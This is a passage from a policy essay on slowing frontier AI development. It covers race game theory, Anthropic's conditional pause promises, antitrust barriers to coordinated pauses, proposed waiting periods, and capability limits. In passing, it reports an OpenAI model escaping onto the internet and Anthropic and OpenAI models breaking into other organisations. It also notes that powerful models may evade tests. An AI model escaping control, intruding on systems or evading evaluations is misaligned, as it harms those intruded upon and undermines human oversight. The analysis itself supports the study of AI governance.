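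Even so, not all restraint has to wait until the end. Stein-Perlman thinks that slowing now mostly doesn't use up the chance to slow later, because a policy that works makes similar policies more likely. The exception is a leading company's lead, which it can use only once, so he prefers early measures that preserve it. A temporary ban on very large runs holds back the leaders while followers catch up, higher compute prices slow everyone about equally, and limiting the spread of ideas slows the followers most. A comment under *more researchers should backchain from “how do I make AGI timelines longer”* similarly distinguishes slowing progress now, which mostly gains time early on, from preparing standards and coordination, which gains time near the end.

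Waiting to act is risky because nobody knows when advanced AI is close. Stein-Perlman acknowledges that many of the advantages of extra time near that point depend on people realising how close it is. Even METR's staff did not foresee the acceleration of 2026, so a government that waits for clear signs could easily act too late.

The acceptable risk of missing the right time depends on what the pause covers. Suppose a government can arrange one worldwide pause of 12 months, and waiting gains either the full 12 months or nothing. If the pause covers only training, acting early gains 2.4 months, so waiting is better if the chance of getting the timing right is above 20%. If the pause also covers chips, acting early gains 7.4 months, and the chance has to be above about 60%. Giving late months extra weight lowers both thresholds. But the calculation counts only months, so it leaves out the further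 loss if a dangerous system already exists by the time the government acts.

Different measures can start at different times. It makes sense to limit chip production early. The limit works slowly, because existing chips and half-finished data centers remain, and the time it gains is not lost when it ends. A stop to training takes effect at once but loses most of its value if it comes a year too soon, so it is better to wait until the danger looks close, provided that someone has already built the means to impose it.

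## Why companies rarely slow alone, and whether one company's restraint changes the others

By the end of July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development, because "intense competitive pressure" kept any single company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each player does best by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated.

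The petition fits an assurance game just as well, in which each company would gladly slow down if it could be sure that its rivals would too. In both this game and the prisoner's dilemma, a company that slows alone loses out. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company still wants to race after its rivals have slowed, so slowing is always a sacrifice and someone has to punish those who refuse. In an assurance game, a company wants to slow if its rivals do, and mainly needs good reason to believe that they will.

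### What a company gains by racing

Grace gives figures that show the difference. Two players each decide whether to build something powerful. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has, which is ten units. She then adds a chance that building destroys everything, whoever does it, which costs both players ten units. The table gives the average result for company A:

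| Company A | Company B | No risk of disaster | 50% risk | Certain disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Builds | Holds back | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| Holds back | Builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Builds | Builds | −1 | −6 | −11 |

With no risk of disaster, whatever B does, A is nine units better off building. This is the ordinary arms race, a prisoner's dilemma. If disaster is certain, A should never build, even if B is building, and good information is enough to stop A. Grace compares this to eating sand, which the whole world avoids without a treaty because hardly anyone wants to do it.

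If the risk of disaster is 50%, A does best by doing whatever B does. Mutual restraint is then stable, but so is a race, and knowing that restraint would be better for both companies is not enough to end it. On these figures, A should hold back only if it is more than 80% sure that B will too. If the risk were 70%, A would need to be only about 29% sure.

With Grace's numbers, the companies are in an arms race when the risk of disaster is below 45% and an assurance game when it is between 45% and 90%. But she made the numbers up, and she notes that human extinction is much worse than ten times the cost of building AI. If a disaster meant a loss of 100 units and losing the race still meant a loss of ten, each company would prefer to hold back alongside the other at any risk above about 8%. Many people who work on AI put the risk higher than that, so the real situation could easily be an assurance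 game.

Each company's decision depends on how it sees the risks and payoffs. A company that puts the risk at 2% will race even if everyone else stops, so a rival that knows this can't count on it to stop. A company may also give a disaster less weight than its full harm to the world, because its shareholders would collect the profits while everyone would share the harm. In the table, the risk is the same whoever builds the AI, but Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. A company that expects to make those choices, but doesn't expect its rivals to, has a reason to build first.

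### How competition wears down safety

Companies also decide how careful to be. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled how much safety competing teams would give up to finish first. In the model, each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

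A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. μ reflects how much skill matters compared with taking risks. When μ is small, the teams have similar skill, so a small cut in safety can decide the race.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s·e to it. But the team was going to win one time in n anyway, and in those cases its AI is now riskier by ε. The gain ε·s·e/μ equals the loss ε/n when

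s = μ/(e·n)

or 1, if the formula gives more than 1. Below that ceiling, doubling the number of teams halves the level of safety, and so does doubling their enmity.

They also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
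|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The surprising result is that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. When every team knows how capable the others are, the best team always wins, but it decides how careful to be by looking at the runner-up. If it is ahead by Δ, it chooses a safety level of Δ/e. At full enmity, a lead of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster, and the leader takes every precaution only if its lead is 1 or more. (When skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. Complete ignorance is still the safest.)

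In the model, if a pause cuts the leader's lead from 1 to 0.3, companies act much more recklessly at the end of the race. A pause by a follower has the opposite effect, because it lets the leader be more careful.

The model leaves a lot out. Its teams can't wait, make agreements or use each other's safety research. Armstrong and colleagues mention that teams may dislike some rivals more than others, have only a vague idea of each other's capability, and adjust over time instead of going straight to the equilibrium. In the comments on *AI arms race*, a LessWrong post about the paper, one reader proposed adding a government regulator, and another comment suggested that developers need some safety just to make their systems work in the real world.

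Agreements matter most here, because the model by Armstrong and colleagues seems to count against openness between companies. In the model, the harm comes from knowing how close a rival is. But they note that secrecy can get in the way of building trust, and that trust might let teams agree to stay away from a dangerous equilibrium. An auditor could confirm that a rival was taking precautions without revealing how capable its models were, which might reassure companies without causing that harm.

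In Grace's more detailed model, two players divide their effort between capability and safety, and part of each player's safety work also helps the other. One of her examples seems to clearly favor racing. The rival puts everything into capability and is more likely to use a victory badly, while a player who puts everything into safety cuts its own chance of winning from 50% to zero. Misaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, plus a 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future.

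The player's best choice in that example is still to put everything into safety. If half of its safety work carries over, the rival wins with half of full safety, which is worth more to the player than a chance of winning with very little safety. Grace thinks her models "probably aren't very good", and the result depends on the rival using the research. But the models show that restraint can be worthwhile even against a rival that never slows down, if the company spends the time on safety work that others can use.

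### Who takes over the lead

In *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* (2022), Scott Alexander imagined a campaign to shame AI companies, modelled on the one against oil companies. He worried that it would mostly hurt the companies most capable of shame, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and give the lead to companies that cared less about safety, like Facebook and Salesforce. He asked whether people would prefer OpenAI to get superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to get it in 2044.

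Whether slowing the careful company helps depends on how much riskier Facebook is and how much good four extra years would do. If the careful company has a 20% chance of causing a disaster and the careless one 30%, slowing the careful company helps only if the extra years cut the careless company's risk by more than a third. Alexander admitted that he had invented the dates, and that a choice between 2030 and 2060 might lead to a different answer.

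It is also hard to know which companies are careful and which would take the lead if the careful ones slowed. Salesforce wasn't on Amodei's 2025 list of companies able to train frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic, which Alexander counted among the careful companies, trained the models that broke into other organisations in 2026. These break-ins make a company's belief that it is more careful than its rivals a poor reason to keep racing. They don't show that the rivals are more careful, since a weaker model may be unable to break in.

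Alexander's history of the field gives another reason for doubt. People worried about AI safety helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and he thinks OpenAI's creation probably started a race with DeepMind. Each new company added a competitor at the frontier, even if it could say it wanted careful people there.

Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out that slowing the leaders causes crowding. More companies end up close to the frontier with smaller gaps between them, which makes it harder for them to coordinate. He expected a slowdown that mainly held back the leading or most cautious companies to do more harm than good. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, more serious competitors and a smaller lead both reduce safety, which supports his view.

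Alexander's objection applies only when a pause lasts long enough for a rival to overtake the leader. Crowding starts on the first day, because the lead shrinks as long as the others keep going. If the closest rivals slow down too, the gaps between them and the leader stay the same, and only companies further back catch up. So whether one company's restraint does harm depends heavily on whether it changes what the others do.

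### Can a careful company pull its rivals up?

Amodei thinks one company's restraint can change the others. He describes a "race to the top" in which a company adopts a responsible practice that attracts recruits, customers and good press, and competitors copy it to avoid losing out on these. When people join Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

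That is his own account of his company's influence. Scaling policies are better evidence. Anthropic published the first one in 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. These frameworks were also a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators is another example of one company influencing another.

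Both practices slow a company far less than a delay would, because it can publish a framework and let in a few evaluators while it keeps training. Neither case shows that rivals would copy a practice that set them back by months.

Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as a race to the top. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. He also suspects that some job candidates praise a practice to look like a good fit for Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of what recruits care about.

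Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company that is behind can still lead a race to the top, though less effectively. Mowshowitz rightly emphasizes this point. If a company in second place keeps much of its influence, it can slow down without giving up on changing the industry, but nobody has measured how much influence it would lose.

Norms can also spread when no one is competing for recruits. Grace gives the example of human genetic modification, which could make a country more competitive. Countries have barely pursued it, though she knows of no explicit agreement between them to hold back. A man in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison. She takes such cases as evidence that countries with very different cultures often settle on similar levels of caution. The comparison with AI is limited, because no one had committed hundreds of billions of dollars to editing babies.

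One company's restraint can also discourage others. If a company slowed down and visibly suffered for it, its rivals might decide never to try. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that badly judged efforts at restraint may cause a backlash without making anything safer.

If the companies are in an assurance game, a voluntary delay can also change what rivals expect. A company that gives up part of its lead while others keep building shows that it isn't set on racing whatever the others do. In Grace's game, with a 50% risk of disaster, a rival should build if it is 60% sure of the company's restraint, but hold back if it is 85% sure. A press release can't change beliefs that much, because a company that meant to race could publish the same one.

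But rivals must be able to see what a company gives up. Outsiders cannot check when Anthropic meant to start the training run it postponed in November, so its delay is a weaker signal than it could have been. Still, a leading company gives up fairly little by delaying briefly to find out whether anyone will follow.

### Anthropic makes its promise conditional

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise from its scaling policy. It had promised to pause development if its safeguards were not ready, even if its rivals continued. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

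Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic is applying to itself an argument close to the one Alexander made in 2022.

People disagree about how much changed. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy already had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. A later version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replies that the old text clearly read as unconditional, which makes the change "massive".

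The escape clause in Anthropic's old policy did let the company relax its strict requirements if rivals were careless. The new policy starts with looser requirements, which Anthropic will tighten if rivals are careful or far behind. If nobody knows what the rivals are doing, only the old policy leads to a pause.

In the July 2026 version, Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. This roughly means a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that has helped double the pace of AI progress.

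- If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that kind of argument, it will delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

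Amodei describes the normal situation as one in which several companies are a few months apart. Neither promise covers that situation if even one of the companies can't show that its models are safe. A single secretive competitor could keep the second promise from ever applying. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either promise applies. It adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

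Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later came to support it. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would break. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. But they acknowledge that a pause under the old policy could have sent a credible signal and pushed others to act.

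Nine months later Anthropic postponed a training run by six weeks anyway. That counts a little against the view that it would never sacrifice anything for restraint, although a six-week delay is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping until its models are safe.

Support for a coordinated slowdown grew over the summer. On 4 June, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. At the end of July, Altman said that pacing AI as it became more capable was "in everyone's interest", and that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the employees' petition. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who signed it, wrote that to survive, people must coordinate to slow the race.

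None of these statements is a conditional commitment. Neither Altman's remarks nor the petition, as Axios describes them, specified which rivals had to join, an acceptable rate of progress or a date. The statements also don't show which game the companies are playing, because a company that hoped to race ahead while its rivals slowed down would be just as willing to recommend a slowdown for everyone.

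### What would make such promises binding

If every company promises to slow down once the others have, they can all continue at full speed without breaking their promises, so the promises have to take effect together. Many treaties deal with this by coming into force only when enough countries have ratified them. Companies could similarly sign a commitment that starts on a set date after the last named rival has signed.

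Such commitments would also have to be hard to withdraw. Anthropic's board can change its scaling policy after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and it has approved four revisions since the February rewrite, most of them minor. Christiano worried about this power in 2023, and the removal of the pause promise confirmed his concern. A rival deciding whether to slow down would want assurance that Anthropic couldn't change its commitment the following month. A long notice period would help, since the rival could then respond before the change took effect.

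Penalties can also discourage companies from building, and in Grace's figures the size needed depends on the risk of disaster. With no risk, a company gains nine units by building, so only a penalty of more than nine would stop it, which is nearly everything at stake. At a 50% risk, a penalty of two units would cut how confident each company needs to be that the other will hold back from 80% to 40%. A penalty of more than four would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did. If the companies are in an assurance game, quite modest penalties could keep a coordinated slowdown in place.

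Damage to a company's reputation is a possible penalty for breaking a promise, but it seems to be small. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments after February. Investors still bought its shares in November. They may not have cared about the broken promise, or may even have preferred a company with fewer restrictions.

A contract with money at stake would bind companies more tightly, but agreeing among themselves to hold back development may break antitrust law. Someone would also have to check compliance, and a company that checks its own gives its rivals little assurance. Williams and Freund argue that if this is a collective action problem, Anthropic's own reasoning should lead it to push harder for regulation. When Anthropic rewrote the policy, Holden Karnofsky, who led the work, thought sufficient regulation did not look likely. By November,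 Amodei was proposing legislation that included limits on the pace of frontier AI.

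## Slowing all the companies in one country

If every frontier company in the United States slowed down together, the nearest competitors still working at full speed would be Chinese. By Amodei's estimate, they are 6 to 12 months behind, while the American companies are only a few months apart. A national slowdown can therefore delay advanced AI for longer than one company slowing down alone. The companies could agree to slow down, or Congress could require them to.

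### Four ways to pause together

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws in software or helping to design biological weapons. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and releasing that model and any similar ones, and would stop publishing related research. The other developers would hear of the failure and do the same. The first developer would then contain the model, work out why it had failed and add safeguards. Work would resume only once the model met a safety threshold.

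This pause would start only when somebody found a danger, unlike the six-month pause that campaigners proposed the same year. Alaga and Schuett left open how dangerous a model must be to fail, and which other models count as similar. How much work stops would depend largely on those two definitions.

Anthropic released a new model in September 2026, two days into OpenAI's 11-day pause. The plan could have delayed that release. If the companies had treated the escape of OpenAI's model onto the internet as a failed test, Anthropic would have had to hold back any similar model.

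Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the plan, which differ in who makes the companies stop:

| Version | Who makes companies stop | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The public, helped by whistleblowers | One company ignores the pressure |
| Pausing agreement | The companies themselves, through a contract with penalties | A company pays the penalty and carries on |
| Mutual auditor | One outside auditor who tests every company's models | Companies refuse to give one auditor so much power |
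| Legal requirement | A regulator that can investigate and fine | Lawmakers never pass it |

They consider a voluntary pause the weakest version of a national slowdown. An auditor shared by all the companies seems particularly promising to them, because it would work fairly well and companies might accept it. Companies could instead hire different auditors, but then a company that had fallen behind might welcome a failed test that stopped the leaders.

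### Why companies' lawyers might say no

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits against the harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause has that form, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

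Safety may not be a defence against an antitrust claim. An association of engineers justified its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI. But a company that signed an agreement to slow down could still face years of litigation and triple damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

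The antitrust risk depends on how companies arrange a pause. A company that decides on its own to pause faces little risk because it has made no agreement. A formal pausing agreement carries the most risk. Alaga and Schuett, who say they are not antitrust experts, expected separate contracts with a third party to avoid the problem. Felstead thinks such contracts are easier to defend but still risky, since one company's failed test would restrict another company's output. He also notes that notification, verification and penalties, which make a pause credible, would help a plaintiff prove that competitors had made an agreement.

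*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes Anthropic asking regulators for guidance on what safety coordination the law permits. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei went further and asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Gold (2026) reported that month, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the defense bill. An earlier Lawfare article suggested a less drastic option, in which the antitrust agencies would announce that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

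Officials were unenthusiastic. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law already leaves room for cooperation on safety, and offered a meeting to any company with a concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for a waiver. He said OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

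These reassurances cover talking about safety, which is much less than agreeing to slow down. In 2014 the antitrust agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq warns that this statement does not necessarily protect companies that coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* adds that the existing protections for joint research would cover such agreements only in part. So companies can probably warn each other about a dangerous flaw, but they would risk breaking antitrust law if they agreed to postpone their next models.

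A law that set the pace would remove most of the difficulty, because a company that obeys a legal requirement is not conspiring with its competitors. Felstead calls such a law the cleanest solution, but in June he saw no sign that Congress was about to pass one.

### Amodei's five rules

In November Amodei outlined what such a law might contain. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises his five principles, which would apply to companies at or near the frontier:

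- **Risk assessments.** A company would assess the risks when it starts training a new frontier model and when it starts using the model internally, as well as before release. It would also have to disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and audits.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the authorities could block its release, its training or its internal use.
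- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company, not just those that have volunteered, would have to let such evaluators check whether its safety practices work as it describes.
- **A waiting period.** For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the wait.
- **Safety standards that rise with capability.** The authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that had reached a set level of capability without the safety and security to match.

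Of these measures, only the waiting period would slow every company on every major new model. Assessments and evaluators mostly produce information, and the power to block a model slows a company only when an official uses it. thezvi doubts that a law could define risk reports well enough to keep a reluctant company from gaming them. Lifland supports giving the government the power to block new models, but expects arguments over many of its decisions because nobody can yet assess these risks reliably.

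The last principle resembles the checkpoints that Amodei suggested in September. Lifland would rather cap the compute that companies may use for AI research. According to NDTV Profit, Amodei thinks such caps may be easier to get around than tests of how a model behaves, though he concedes that powerful models may evade tests.

A compute cap works even when nobody can tell whether a model is safe, whereas a checkpoint system would let through a model that fools its testers. But an agency would have to keep lowering the cap as methods improved. A country could use both, so that the cap would still limit companies if the tests were bad.

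### What a wait does to the pace

Suppose that a company produces a new generation of models every four months, and that each generation helps to build the next. If a 90-day wait adds about three months to each cycle, the company gets through 12/7 generations a year, or about 1.7, instead of 12/4, or 3. Shorter waits do less:

| Wait | Months per generation | Generations per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 |
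| 14 days | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| 60 days | 6 | 2 |
| 90 days | 7 | 1.7 |

This is the most a wait could delay progress, because the calculation assumes that all work on the next generation stops until the wait is over. In practice, researchers would carry on with the previous model and lose only the extra help the new one would have given them. If the new model would have made research 10% faster, a three-month wait would delay progress by about eight days (3 × (1 − 1/1.1) months). If it would have doubled the speed of research, the delay would be a month and a half.

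A wait therefore has little effect while each model speeds up research only slightly, but a much larger one once AI is rapidly accelerating its own development. This is presumably why Amodei compared such a wait to "a control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the reaction from running away, in a passage quoted in Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*.

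Lifland's estimates also fall well below the upper bound. He estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait starting in January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if maintained throughout the acceleration, would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. He estimates that the company's six-week pretraining delay would delay them by two to three days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low. All these figures are very uncertain, but they suggest that a short wait after every model slows progress more than a longer delay to a single training run.

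Lifland assumed that the rule would cover every small improvement, which he acknowledged was generous. Amodei's version covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by improving its models in many small steps. To prevent this, an agency would need to compare each model with the last one that completed a waiting period, so that the small steps added up.

Anthropic's 14-day rule deliberately exempts safety and security research. Once the company has confirmed that a new model is safe to use internally, its staff may use it for this research during the wait, according to Mynavi News. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work. Safety work is hard to separate from work on capabilities, since cleaner training data can make a model both better behaved and more capable. The exemption still makes sense, because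 it gives safety researchers two weeks with each new model before the people working on its successor can use it. Embedded evaluators could check who was using the model during that time and for what.

### OpenAI's limit on how smart AI may become

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. At the first one, they would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model.

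The proposal builds on an essay of 22 November in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked developers to agree on shared measures of progress, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The measure OpenAI prefers, alongside other tests, is perplexity. A language model predicts text by giving a probability to each piece that might come next, and perplexity measures how well it does this:

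perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of pieces in the test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. Lower perplexity is better. A model that gave every correct piece a probability of 1/8 would score 8, and a perfect predictor would score 1. OpenAI calls perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ".

Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is much better suited to tracking progress than to setting a limit. It is easy to measure and usually improves smoothly as developers add compute. But the score depends on the test text and on how a model divides it into pieces, so companies would have to agree on both and keep the text out of their training data. Reinforcement learning and better tools can also make a model far better at tasks such as hacking without making it any better at predicting text.

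The measure also fits badly with a limit defined "relative to people". Language models have long been better than people at guessing the next word, even models that were very bad at most human jobs. A perplexity score therefore can't show how far ahead of people a model is at the things that matter for control, so the limit would have to depend mostly on the "other evaluations". OpenAI has not said how it would combine these measures.

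NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman described the plan as "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. OpenAI has decided to publish its own perplexity figures over time, which gives its rivals something to compare. But the proposal sets no numerical limit and gives nobody the power to stop a company that exceeds a limit, whereas Amodei's outline gives that power to the authorities. If the companies adopted OpenAI's thresholds by private agreement, they would also face the antitrust problem.

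### What binds American companies now

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. None of the reported terms limits how fast a company may improve its models.

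Amodei welcomed the accord but does not think it is enough. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he argues that even one company breaking its voluntary commitments could put the public at risk.

No US law in force appears to limit the pace of frontier AI. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't limit how soon they can train their next model. New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027. A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The bill would go much further than Amodei's outline, but it has not become law.

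### How much time a national slowdown gains

The formula for one company's pause also applies to a country. If every American company paused, the pause would delay advanced AI by at most the American lead over China, plus the time Chinese developers would lose by having less American work to learn from.

Suppose American companies lead Chinese ones by nine months and a fifth of Chinese progress depends on American work. If every American company stopped for two years and China gained nothing from the pause, advanced AI would arrive about 14 months late (9 + 0.2 × 24 = 13.8), and it would arrive in China first.

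A waiting period is a much smaller step. Lifland's median delay of up to five months is shorter than even a six-month lead, so advanced AI would arrive later worldwide by the full delay, and American companies would probably still be first. If the wait had its maximum effect, three generations that would have taken 12 months would take 21, and a nine-month lead would disappear. So the United States could probably impose a wait of two or three months per model on its own without falling behind, but not the many years of slowdown that Lifland thinks safety requires.

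### Is it better to save the lead for later?

Carl Shulman, who has long studied the risks of advanced AI, thinks an early American slowdown could make a catastrophe more likely. He was replying to *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (Sharpe, 2025), an essay against the idea that someone will inevitably build AGI. Shulman argued that a country needs time it can spend on safety without losing the race. If the United States slows down without an agreement and China doesn't, the American lead shrinks, leaving less time to stop when the danger is greatest. He compared this to NATO destroying all its nuclear weapons at once and then facing nuclear extortion from Russia and China.

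Shulman supported giving governments the power to stop reckless projects at AI companies, and agreements between governments to use that power together. In reply, Sharpe agreed that a pause is useful only if it is universal.

Another participant in the discussion suggested three ways Shulman could be wrong. China might take such a large lead that it had more slack than anyone before. It might feel less pressure and pause as well. Or it might slow down because it had been copying American models and smuggling American chips. Shulman thought the first two were possible but less likely. He saw some truth in the third, but expected the gap to shrink anyway and most of the slowing to come early, when it matters less.

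Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, disagrees. She would prefer a global pause, but she thinks even a unilateral one would make the world safer, because other countries would take longer to work out for themselves what they now learn from American research. She also thinks the danger is already too great to postpone a slowdown.

Shulman's argument is strong against a long stop well before AI becomes dangerous. If a late day of slowdown is worth two early ones, as Christiano guesses, four months of lead used too early would have been worth eight if the country had saved them. But by late 2026 Christiano thought dangerous systems might be 6 to 18 months away, which leaves much less time to save the lead for. A waiting period also uses little of the lead until AI is greatly speeding up research, which is roughly when Shulman would want to use it.

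### Protecting the lead

To keep China from catching up while American companies slow down, Amodei wants to lengthen the American lead. He wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off remote access from China to data centers elsewhere, according to InfoCom. He also wants better protection for model weights and secret methods, and tougher measures against distillation. thezvi reports that he backs the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills.

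Export controls like these could extend the American lead a great deal if they worked. Suppose that American companies are 24 months from some capability and Chinese companies are 33 months from it. If the controls cut the speed of Chinese progress by a fifth, China would need about 41 months, and the American lead would grow from 9 months to about 17. But the extra time builds up slowly, so the controls would add little to the lead on a capability that is only a few months away. Chinese companies can also keep using the chips they already have.

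A national slowdown would make export controls more important. American companies that train less may buy fewer chips, and chipmakers would look for other customers. Without the controls, some of those chips could go to China and shorten the delay in advanced AI. Securing models against theft matters even more, because a stolen model could let China catch up in a day, however long the American lead had been.

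President Trump has cited the risk of China catching up to argue for lighter rules. thezvi thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and larger than Amodei suggests. The figures here support that view for a modest waiting period, but not for an open-ended American pause unless it persuaded China to stop as well. Lifland would take that chance, and wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, then resume as slowly as it safely can if negotiations fail.

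### Would the rules mainly protect Anthropic?

Many critics think the leading companies want regulation because it would keep competitors out. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, repeats the charge and describes regulatory capture as a dominant company shaping rules to protect itself instead of the public. Ferguson compared asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption to "moat-digging".

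Audits, secure computing and embedded evaluators cost money, and Anthropic can afford them more easily than a small company trying to reach the frontier. A private agreement on pace would also let the leading companies slow down without fear of losing customers to each other.

But the details of Amodei's proposal don't fit the charge well. His rules would apply only at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would escape them. The waiting period would most hurt whichever company uses its own models most effectively to build the next ones, and Anthropic is probably one of the leaders at this. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to stay liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they follow every rule. A company seeking protection would normally ask for the opposite on both points.

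Amodei's motives also don't affect whether the rules would work. A waiting period would slow AI by the same amount whether he proposed it out of fear or to raise his company's share price.

Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that if AI is as important as its makers claim, a small group of companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". His objection is a good reason to prefer legislation to a private agreement. If Congress set the waiting period, the companies would not need a waiver to observe it, and Cohere could argue publicly against the bill before it became law.

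## How a worldwide limit could be enforced

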